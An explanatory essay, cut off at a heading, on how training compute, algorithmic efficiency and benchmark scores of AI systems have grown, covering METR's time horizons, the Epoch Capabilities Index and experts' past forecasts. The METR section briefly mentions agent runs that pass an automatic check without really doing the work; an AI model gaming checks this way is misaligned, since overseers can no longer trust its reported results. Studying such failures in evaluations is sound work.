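New designs explain only part of the improvement from AlexNet to recent models, the largest of which also took about a billion times as many arithmetic operations to train. Analysts usually attribute progress to three inputs: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), the amount and quality of the training data, and better algorithms. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, so a model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance.

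Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", calculates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first counts operations:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and its addition as separate operations. The factor of 3 covers computing the output and then backpropagation, which takes about twice as much work. The second method starts from the hardware. Two GPUs running for five and a half days at a third of their top speed give 5.0 × 10¹⁷, which is close to the first estimate.

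Data is harder to treat as a separate input. For a transformer language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model on more text therefore uses more compute, so listing the amount of data separately would count it twice. Better text, however, improves the model without adding operations, and most studies cannot separate its effect from that of better algorithms.

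### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI found that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Faster chips contributed, but compute grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most projects before 2014 used one to eight GPUs.

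Later growth has been slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated set of estimates from a research institute, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020 (90% interval: 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. Over five years, OpenAI's rate would multiply compute by about 200,000, and Epoch's by about 3,000.

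The two figures measure slightly different things. OpenAI selected well-known results, from any field, that had used a lot of compute for their time. Its period began when two graphics cards were enough to win ImageNet, and some of the early growth was a one-time move from a few chips to hundreds. The largest training run that Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet. That is a doubling roughly every five months from 2012 to 2025.

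Most of this growth has come from spending. By Epoch's estimates, training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 per year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, very near the measured growth in compute. (The match is a little lucky, since the chip figure covers a shorter period and the gains came in spurts.)

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

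Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by how much less compute newer methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained published image networks and recorded the compute each had used when it first matched their copy of AlexNet, which got 79.1% of images right with five guesses. EfficientNet, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 4 passes through the images instead of 90, and each pass used half as many operations. Over the seven years between the two networks, the required compute halved every 16 months. This was somewhat faster than chips improved under Moore's law, which would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

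The measurement is concrete but somewhat sensitive to training choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Smoothing the newer networks' learning-rate schedules often changed the result by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought they had underestimated progress, because their method measures only the gains made after a capability exists. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own advance, which was to do what earlier methods could have done only with vastly more compute, if at all.

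A second approach fits a formula to many published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, modelled ImageNet accuracy as a function of compute, number of training images and year of publication. They counted the improvement explained by year, after allowing for the other two, as algorithmic. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

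They also divided the credit for particular improvements, which is difficult because the inputs interact. Suppose an old system scores 60%. More compute alone would raise that to 70%, a better algorithm alone to 75%, and both together to 80%. Compute then adds ten points if it is counted first and five if it is counted second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each input's contribution over all orders, giving 7.5 points to compute and 12.5 to the algorithm. By this rule, better algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer residual network of 2015, and compute for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large vision transformer of 2022, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for more images.

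Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and score on standard collections of text, and started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average next-token loss, E is the part that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Ho's team replaced the parameter count N and the token count D with "effective" values that grow by a constant percentage each year, as if every parameter and token became more useful over time. If, for example, effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because the two growth rates add up. The team's estimate is also about 8 months, with a 95% interval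 of 5 to 14. They estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, with a wide interval of 3 to 46.

| Study | Task and period | Compute needed halves every | 95% interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 16 months | None given | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 4 to 25 months | 2.5× |
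| Ho and colleagues | Language modelling, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 5 to 14 months | 2.8× |

### Effective compute

Effective compute puts the two kinds of growth into one number:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown estimated the combined effect of more compute and more efficient algorithms from 2012 to 2018. The physical compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period, and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, judging by the best network of 2018. Multiplying these figures suggests that matching the systems of 2018 with the methods of 2012 would have required scaling those methods up about 7.5 million times, assuming that they kept improving with scale. Hernandez and Brown called this estimate speculative, partly because the 25 comes from image recognition and many of the largest runs were for other tasks.

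Ho and colleagues estimated that effective compute for language models grew 22-billion-fold between 2014 and 2023, the product of a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute and a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute accounted for about 20 of the 34 doublings. Their Shapley analysis attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Compute therefore probably contributed more than algorithms in language, while the two contributed about equally in image recognition.

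The figure of 22,000 is somewhat doubtful because it extrapolates a yearly rate over nine years, and Ho's team pointed out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. They also did not claim that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a huge old one. Effective compute is still convenient for forecasters, and Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast uses the same components.

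### Why the estimates range from about 3 to 60 times a year

More recent estimates of efficiency gains in language models range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. At the low end, the compute needed for a given result halves about every seven and a half months, and at the high end, about every two months. Some of this spread is noise, but the studies also differ in what they hold fixed and what they count.

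Estimates of how fast algorithms improve depend heavily on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu used their own model to calculate how long it took for the compute needed to reach several levels of ImageNet accuracy, with one guess per image, to halve. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months for 88%, which would mean an efficiency gain of more than 200,000 times a year. Gains from new methods look modest when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a bit more compute. When the target is near the limit of what old methods could ever do, the saving looks almost infinite. A high estimate can therefore be correct for a demanding benchmark but a poor guide to anything else.

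Studies also count different stages of training. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining, leaving out later improvements such as fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning. An estimate based on finished models and difficult benchmarks would include these and better data. Measuring in dollars adds further factors. Hernandez and Brown mention a competition in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year because of better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips.

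The hardest problem is that efficiency gains can depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), argue that the gains are larger at large scale, so the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. If a new design saves nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP but reduces the compute needed tenfold at 10²⁴ FLOP, a large company would see a great deal of progress while a university group with small models would see none. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a real case, in which a small vision transformer performed badly when Andrej Karpathy gave it only as much compute as a convolutional network of 1989 had used.

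If this is right, multiplying physical compute by a single efficiency factor is a mistake. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the point with two formulas for capability C, given algorithms A and training compute T:

C = A × T and C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10 and A rises from 10 to 1,000, the first formula gives a hundredfold gain, while the second gives none until T rises too. The second formula is deliberately extreme, but it shows why a shortage of compute could also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider this a serious possibility. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another reading of their result, which is that researchers may have invented methods that suit large scale because compute was growing, and would have found other methods if it had not. This is hard to settle from the historical record, because compute grew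 throughout.

A reasonable central estimate is that pretraining efficiency grew about threefold a year, on average, over the decade to 2023, though the data are quite compatible with a factor anywhere from 2 to 5. Estimates many times higher mostly measure something else, so they are unsuitable for pretraining or for adding to a separate allowance for better data.

### The projected cost of a lower ImageNet error

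*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) is one of two well-known analyses that used this kind of arithmetic to argue that deep learning would run into limits. In theory, under standard statistical assumptions, halving a model's error takes at least four times as much data. If the number of parameters has to grow with the data, it takes at least sixteen times as much compute, so compute rises with at least the fourth power of performance. In practice, compute for ImageNet models had risen with about the ninth power (95% interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error took roughly 500 times as much compute.

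Thompson and colleagues then extrapolated, assuming that the past relation between compute and error would continue and that hardware prices would stay the same. The best ImageNet error with one guess was 11.5% at the time, and training such a model cost about $1 million. On the more optimistic of their two curves, an error of 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion, and an error of 1% would cost $10²⁰, far more than the world economy produces in a year. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that deep learning could not reach these targets along current trends and needed fundamentally more efficient methods.

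The $100 billion figure depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of nine, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times as much compute, rather than 100,000. The 100,000 figure corresponds to an exponent of about 14, which Thompson's team had obtained from a cruder measure of compute, hardware capacity multiplied by training time. The team had also estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, but did not include this in the projected costs.

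ImageNet error fell after 2020, reaching about 9% with ViT-e in 2022, but it did not reach 5% in the years for which Erdil and Besiroglu had data. Some of the improvement took relatively little compute. The 2020 record-holder had trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips, while the best classifier of 2021 needed two days on 512, although the chips may not have been identical. The projection has not really failed for ImageNet, but it has not been tested much either, because nobody spent billions of dollars on ImageNet classification.

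The broader claim, that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", has held up much worse. Thompson's team judged about 10²⁸ FLOP prohibitive, but Grok 4 used about a twentieth of that only five years later. Companies paid for language models that many people wanted to use, and no one could have predicted this from a curve fitted to ImageNet results. The growth in compute does not show whether its environmental impact is acceptable.

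### The projected cost of continued growth

Thompson's team asked how much compute better results would need. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, asked how long anyone could afford the growth in compute that OpenAI had reported. Carey (2018) had raised the same problem in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, shortly after OpenAI published its figures.

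Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaflop-days (one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second) and estimated that each cost about $450 on Google's chips. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop-days to train. If the compute used in the largest training run doubled every 3.4 months, that run would need about a million petaflop-days by the end of 2021 and cost $450 million. The largest run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still exceed US output by May 2027.

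Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, and that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would have needed all of these chips for three years. Splitting a model over thousands of chips was another obstacle, because the chips spent more and more time passing results to one another, and some experts doubted that developers could go much further. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and perhaps already had, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date.

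They were right about this. The trend implied a training run of about 6 billion petaflop-days by mid-2025, but Grok 4 took about 6 million, about a thousandth of that. By the end of June 2026, no one had spent a sum equal to the US national product on a model. OpenAI's 2018 analysis had said only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that it might last several more years.

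However, Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to rest far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to shift their attention from computing power to training and attracting researchers. Growth in compute did slow from more than 10 times a year to about 5, which broke the earlier exponential trend, but compute remained important. Grok 4 used slightly more of it than a hypothetical model with 100 trillion parameters, which they had expected to occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year at a cost of over $2 billion. They thought a nation-state could afford that, and a private company used that much compute within four years.

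The limits they described still apply, and the sums are now much larger. In 2018 OpenAI argued that absolute limits were far off because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware of every kind. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI alone is approaching that amount, although much of it goes to running models rather than training them. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 per year, half the growth factor for training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far expanded faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Once their share is large, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production, unless the world builds chips and data centres faster than it does now.

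## How fast measured capabilities have risen

Benchmark scores are the longest record of what extra compute and better methods achieved. In the ImageNet contest, the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017. Progress after 2014 slowed much more in percentage points than in relative terms. The error fell by almost ten points in the two years after AlexNet's 2012 win and by less than five in the next three, but the time it took to halve rose only from about 19 months to about 23.

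### The human figure for ImageNet

Accounts of the contest often compare these results with a human error of about 5%, a figure that comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label test images. One studied the validation images to learn the categories, then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1%, about 1.7 points lower than that of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The other person's error was 12.0%. For the 204 images that both people labelled, the organisers also calculated an "optimistic" human error by counting an answer as correct if either person got it right. This error was 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

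*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, which it described as the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits the residual network of late 2015, which was the first contest winner below that figure.) The 0.16-point lead means little, because the human figure comes from a sample of 1,500 images, and chance alone can easily move it by half a point.

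The comparison also tested more than eyesight. People made most of their mistakes by confusing similar categories or not thinking of the right one, even though the labelling program showed 13 example pictures beside each category name. A network trained on all 1,000 categories scores every one of them for each picture, so it can't fail to consider the right one. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

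### How long benchmarks lasted

Researchers replaced ImageNet with harder tests in many fields, and models saturated most of these sooner. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of English comprehension tasks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions. ARC-AGI-2 has coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part.

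| Benchmark | Early score | Late score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 28.2% (2010) | 2.25% (2017) | 7 years |
| GLUE | about 70 (April 2018) | about 88, human level 87 (mid-2019) | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (May 2019) | 90.3, human level 89.8 (January 2021) | 20 months |
| MMLU | 44% (September 2020) | over 90% (September 2024) | 4 years |
| MATH | 7% (March 2021) | 95% (September 2024) | 3½ years |
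| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | about 98% (September 2026) | 14 months |

Test conditions changed as scores rose. GPT-3 answered the MMLU questions directly after seeing five examples, while the best models of 2024 reasoned at length first. The late MATH score comes from a sample of 500 test problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 launched with 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved all but one of the 43. It later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Correcting faulty problems may have contributed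 to the rise, but it cannot account for most of it.

The table does not show a steady shortening, since GLUE lasted only 15 months in 2018 and 2019. How long a benchmark lasts depends on its difficulty as well as on the pace of progress. GLUE started at 70 points with human performance only 17 points away. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath wanted tasks that the models of the day would fail, so going from almost nothing to high scores within about a year is better evidence of speed. (ARC-AGI-2 is the loosest entry in the table, because a score of 85% still leaves some room to tell systems apart.)

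The measured gain also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI gives the best score on FrontierMath as 2.0% when a forecasting survey opened at the end of 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% almost immediately after the survey opened, so the gain for 2025 is 39 points or 17, depending on which score is the baseline. Over the same year, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, and from 35% to 82% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

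### METR's time horizon

A test with a maximum score can measure progress for only a few years before models approach that score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, which has no upper limit. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation arrives at this number. It starts with more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates.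 The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it passed the check without really doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.9 has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

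The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which it then credited with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

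| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one work week (new tasks) |

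The figures up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The re-estimation alone raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Only 5 of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. When a model completes most of the long tasks, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate drops to half depends heavily on a few results. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

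In November 2026, METR updated its results with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times behind these figures are estimates, so the new tasks allow longer horizons to be measured but don't make the measurements much more reliable.

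An independent check suggests that METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time as well.

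Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost evenly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

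### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from nearly 40 existing benchmarks to place models on one scale. Averaging the scores would not work, because few models have been run on all the benchmarks and 80% on a hard one indicates greater capability than 80% on an easy one.

The index borrows its solution from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

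expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Suppose an old model scored 73% on an easy test, a new model scored 73% on a hard test, and a third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. With a slope of 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3 units more difficult. The old and new models are each 1 unit above the test they took, so the new model is 3 units ahead of the old one, even though they share no test. Overlaps of this kind allow the scale to continue after single benchmarks saturate.

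The units of Epoch AI's scale have no natural meaning. For reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. By November, the newer models Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, led the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Each score is uncertain by a few points. For example, o1-mini, from September 2024, has a score of 136.6 with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0.

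ECI and METR's time horizon roughly agree on the pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The agreement is a bit less reassuring than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

### The speed-up of 2024

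Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. Using the same break-point method on METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, 40%, in October 2024.

METR's doubling times differ a great deal, mainly because they cover different periods, so quoting one without its period can make progress look several times faster or slower. In the January 2026 estimates, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (a factor of about 3.6 a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17). Most later estimates, from METR and others, are around four months, or a factor of 8 a year.

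Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim more thoroughly by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted later results almost as well, so the analysis supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact size.

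The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. Even so, the result fits the narrower view that progress sped up only where a program can check the answer, which makes reinforcement learning work well.

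Fithian's finding also means that some of the apparent acceleration in METR's series could come from the scale, because the leading models crossed its easy stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, at some point between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That stretch cannot explain why horizons kept doubling quickly after early 2025, on a harder part of the scale, and the problem does not apply to the ECI. The 2024 speed-up was probably real for programming and mathematics, but there is little evidence for other fields.

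### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

Public models' scores show little sign of a second acceleration. Epoch finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. The score rose 24 points from o1 to GPT-6 Astra in a little over 20 months, also about 14 a year. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, measured a slightly faster 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 3.6-month doubling time that METR found in November is also close to earlier estimates.

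The best evidence for a further speed-up comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, including results for unreleased models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.

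Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would make its progress faster than the frontier's. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

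In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development), Zvi accepts that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. Those models could be an early sign that frontier progress is speeding up, but the public record through September 2026 mostly shows the pace set in 2024 continuing.

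### Faulty and leaked questions

A benchmark score can be too high or too low, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, shows both errors. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. In its review of the year, Epoch doubted that faulty problems were lowering that score, because separate analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the automatic tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

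That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A system that solved every problem correctly, but differently from the original programmers, might therefore score only about 84%. Epoch had counted 87% of the problems as solved by at least one model. Leaked answers may explain part of the difference, since the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that reproduces the original fix from its training data can pass a test that other correct fixes would fail.

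### Reliability and real work

METR's best-known figure also uses a low standard of success, a 50% success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this does not show whether AI systems perform reliably, and he considers unreliability their main weakness. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about four hours. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends look very similar and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It does not measure a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

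The tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic test.

Companies have begun to publish figures on how well AI agents do in-house work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Employees may hand over different tasks as the agents improve, so the trend does not measure changes in the models alone.

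After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculates time horizons at 80% success of about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates at the same success rate based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure the tasks, since an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Even a full tenfold correction would leave those estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

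Work that calls for judgment is harder to score. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them good enough to use (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR did see some progress on evaluation design, where it placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model of the year before had been clearly below it. At Epoch AI, Hong similarly tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

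## Whether experts foresaw which methods would come next

Benchmark scores measure what AI systems can do, regardless of technique. Researchers choosing what to work on also have to guess which techniques will succeed, and since 2012 several prominent researchers have written down their guesses. Few gave a date, so judging these guesses often requires first deciding what would have proved them wrong.

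### Karpathy on computer vision, 2012

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published a gloomy essay titled *The state of Computer Vision and AI* on 22 October 2012, within two weeks of the ImageNet results. Karpathy (2012) discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, presses a foot on the scale and bystanders laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how a scale works, infer that the man can't see the foot, and anticipate his confusion. The vision systems of the day put a single label on an image or drew boxes around objects.

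Karpathy disagreed with people who thought that much more data and a better training recipe would be enough, and wrote that "we are missing many crucial pieces of the puzzle". He suspected that computers would need a learning architecture he could barely imagine, as well as embodiment, meaning years of continuous experience in which they could act on the world.

In March 2023 Karpathy, by then at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved the picture from his essay, although he worried that the essay might have been in its training data. GPT-4 was a large transformer with no body, trained to predict the next token, which is much closer to the approach he had doubted than to the one he had proposed.

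Karpathy wrote only that embodiment "may" be needed. He also expected that getting the right training data would be as much of a problem as the reasoning. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, reads the essay mainly as a claim that a system needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that claim has held up well. Much of that knowledge came from text, which Karpathy had mentioned only as something others would "maybe" add to images and video.

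### The gelato bet, 2014

In 2014 the leading program for finding objects in photographs was R-CNN, from the University of California, Berkeley. Pascal VOC, the standard test, had too few labelled images to train a large network, and the usual remedy had been to pretrain on unlabelled images. R-CNN's developers instead pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and got much better results.

Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, both professors at Berkeley, disagreed about whether those labels were necessary. On 23 September 2014, Efros bet Malik a gelato that within a year some method would match R-CNN on Pascal VOC without any additional human labels.

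Efros lost. With two colleagues, he had trained a network to work out the relative position of two patches from the same photograph, a task that needs no labels. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) reports that this pretraining raised the detection score by about 6 points over training from scratch, but left it about 8 points behind R-CNN. This was the best result then known without outside labels. The work also showed that a network could solve such a task without learning anything about objects. Camera lenses produce slight colour fringes that vary across the picture, and the network could use them to tell where a patch came from.

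By 2017, with stronger networks, the gap on this test had narrowed to about four points. In November 2019, Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook published MoCo, a label-free method that beat pretraining on ImageNet labels in seven tests of finding and outlining objects, including some on Pascal VOC. Efros had correctly predicted the field's direction, but this result came about four years later than he expected.

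Malik's side has more in its favor than the deadline. Labels remained an efficient way to train a vision network, and in early 2021 the leading label-free methods still took roughly ten times as much computation as pretraining with labels. Learning without labels made its biggest difference in language, which the bet did not cover.

### The *Nature* review, 2015

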